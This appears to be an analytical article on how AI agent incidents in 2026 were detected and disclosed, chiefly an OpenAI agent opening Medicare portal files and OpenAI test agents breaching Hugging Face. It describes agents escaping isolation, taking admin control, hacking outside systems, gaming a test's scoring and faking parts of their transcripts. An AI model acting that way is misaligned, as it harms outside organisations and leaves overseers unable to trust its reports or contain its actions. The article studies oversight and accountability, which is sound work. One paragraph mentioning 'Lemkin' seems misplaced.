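An internal OpenAI agent that no customer was using opened non-public files on an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public products, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health-statistics institute. It then got into a statistics portal that the government agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health-insurance programme.

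Information Age reconstructed the dates from e-mails and text messages that the government later released to parliament. They are in Australian time, which is why the access falls on 19 June rather than 18 June:

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opens the files | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI e-mails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
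| Agency's security staff read the e-mail | 11 September | 84 |
| Agency confirms the weakness in the portal | 15 September | 88 |
| Prime minister's office has been told | 19 September | 92 |
| Government announces the breach | 24 September | 97 |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It took almost eight weeks to notice what its agent had done and another four to tell anyone. It then wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. The government lost more time before its senior officials heard, but the agency had already confirmed the weakness by then.

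Services Australia held the website's records but had not noticed the agent's access. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, wanted the government's investigation to find out why. OpenAI, which held the agent's records, found the incident only because it went back through what Information Age describes as billions of evaluation and training runs.

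After the e-mail, the agency could confirm for itself that the weakness existed. It was harder to establish what the agent had read. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The government also believes that the agent saw no personal data, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). That is probably correct, but the assurance relied at least partly on OpenAI's review of its own agent.

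Lemkin had paid for his agent, written its instructions and kept a record of the conversation. Services Australia was not the agent's customer, so the incident was not an unauthorized action in the usual sense. It had neither the instructions nor the conversation, and no contract under which it could demand OpenAI's logs. The only independent record an outsider has in such a case is the log of its own system.

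OpenAI's later conduct suggests the delay was avoidable. Infobae reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that OpenAI's response had not been good enough. He said the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to warn the government of New South Wales about another case of improper access within 48 hours.

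### What Hugging Face could establish alone

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It said it had reported the attack to the police but did not know who was responsible. The main intrusion began on 11 July, and Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access by 13 July.

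Hugging Face worked out most of what had happened from its own logs. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Reading them by hand would have taken too long, so it wanted an AI model to help. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, commercial providers' safety filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face therefore ran an open Chinese model, GLM 5.2, on its own computers, which also kept the logs and the stolen passwords inside the company. A customer planning for incidents might want to check whether its usual AI product will analyse an attack.

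The investigation found that the agents had gained enough control to change some of Hugging Face's private source code. It found no sign that they had altered any public models or datasets. The second finding was the most important one for the many organizations that download models from the platform, since altered weights could have spread to all of them. An organization with an older copy of a model could check whether the model had changed by comparing hashes.

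However, Hugging Face could not tell from the logs which model was behind the attack or which company was running it. It found out only when OpenAI got in touch on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

### What OpenAI noticed, and when

The agents had been taking an OpenAI test of hacking ability, in an environment meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. OpenAI's technical report lists several earlier signs of trouble:

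- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and using the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the hacking test. The on-call team advised that it was not necessary to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July.

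The attack on Hugging Face began four days later. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. Logging does not seem to have been the main problem, since people had seen parts of the behaviour weeks before. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which calls the incident a "warning shot", says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance.

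OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to a quicker response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws the harsher conclusion from the same report that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. Both descriptions fit the dates, but almost everything publicly known about who noticed what inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI.

### Six days at OpenAI's offices

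OpenAI also let in three outside researchers, two from METR, an organization that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They published their account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's, and were unusually open about the terms of their work. They report that they worked at OpenAI for six days instead of the planned two because OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data.

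OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI had asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI also set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the signs from May, when people at OpenAI first saw agents communicating. The researchers were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

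OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they mark a removal. One marked removal concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, which anyone looking for the cause would want to know. The researchers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

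Shortly before the investigation, METR had set out what a thorough inquiry of this kind would need, as The Decoder reports. The researchers got some of it:

| What METR said investigators need | What the three researchers had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model behind about 5% of the agents, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |
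| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Not part of the agreed questions |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model, so even its own researchers couldn't use it. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody outside the company could test whether the model would behave the same way again.

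Wijk and colleagues checked whether the transcripts were reasonably complete by picking 100 messages at random from the agents' board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. This method is good for any customer that receives logs from a vendor and has a second record to compare them with. The researchers also found that agents had faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The fakes they found were small, obvious experiments, but they show why a customer shouldn't rely on an agent's log alone when the receiving system keeps its own.

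The researchers had far too much text to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They saw no specific case of it lying to them but could not rule this out, and they found errors in its work.

Despite these limits, the outside account was useful. It found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, and it concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scoring worked. OpenAI's summary also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scoring, but puts more emphasis on their search for solutions online. A customer who had only OpenAI's account would have missed this difference, which is relevant to deciding how far to trust an agent.

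### The cases nobody hears about

An incident becomes public only if someone detects it and someone then discloses it, so the public record can be very misleading about which failures are common. Suppose vendors misuse data 100 times and people detect 2 of those cases, while AI agents take 20 serious unauthorized actions and people detect 18. If half of the detected cases become public, the record will show one case of data misuse and nine unauthorized actions, although misuse was five times as common.

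Disclosure has often been up to the vendor. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could decide for themselves whether to notify victims of their agents. Both said they would welcome a law requiring notification. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face attack did not meet California's narrow definition of an incident that developers must report.

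Outsiders have found other cases from traces that agents left in public. On 24 May 2026, agents began posting links on a little-used German wiki for software developers. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and started deleting the links, according to a timeline by Simon Willison, but the agents returned two weeks later and made about 13,000 edits in a week. The moderator could see every edit but didn't know who was behind them. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers later connected the agents to OpenAI, partly because about half of the accounts had names that referred to the company. The activity also stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site. Satter noted for Reuters that OpenAI discussed the incident publicly only after the agency had written about it.

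A second article in Fortune (2026) describes similar traces that further searching found on a chemistry teacher's wiki, on text-sharing sites and in a university's public visitor statistics. These agents were easy to find because they wrote on open pages, and many all but identified themselves. Agents that read private files under a neutral account name would leave much less for volunteers to find.

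OpenAI's prominence in these cases is therefore poor evidence that its agents behave worse than other companies' agents, since it may partly reflect how hard the company and its critics have looked. Infobae reports that after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. The result is useful, but outsiders can't check the search.

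Investigators may also hold back criticism. Wijk and colleagues say they knew a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

Even the delays in published cases are probably shorter than is typical. OpenAI found the Medicare access after 54 days, but published cases leave out incidents that nobody has found yet, including those that will take the longest to discover.

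### The cases side by side

| Case | Who noticed | Evidence | Time to notice | What the affected party could verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum trains on users' photos | NBC News, then the FTC | The company's confirmation and the FTC's investigation | About 20 months | Almost nothing |
| Ring employee watches customers' videos | A colleague | The employee's behaviour at work | Several months | Nothing |
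| HubSpot plans to pool contact details | Customers | Published terms | Days, before the launch | The terms and settings, but not where data went |
| Altered Amazon Q extension | Security researchers, and the attacker's own statement | Text in the extension's code | Six days | The installed version and its contents |
| Altered LiteLLM package | A developer | A computer that ran out of memory | Hours | The installed version, unless the vendor ran it |
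| Replit agent deletes a database | The customer | Missing records and the chat history | Almost immediately | The deletion, his instructions and the restored data |
| OpenAI agent opens Medicare files | OpenAI | A review of past agent runs | 54 days, and 83 until it told the agency | The weakness in the portal, after the e-mail |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Its own logs | About two days | The sequence of events, but not whose agents they were |
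| OpenAI agents edit a German wiki | A moderator | Unwanted edits | Nine days | Every edit, but not who ran the agents |
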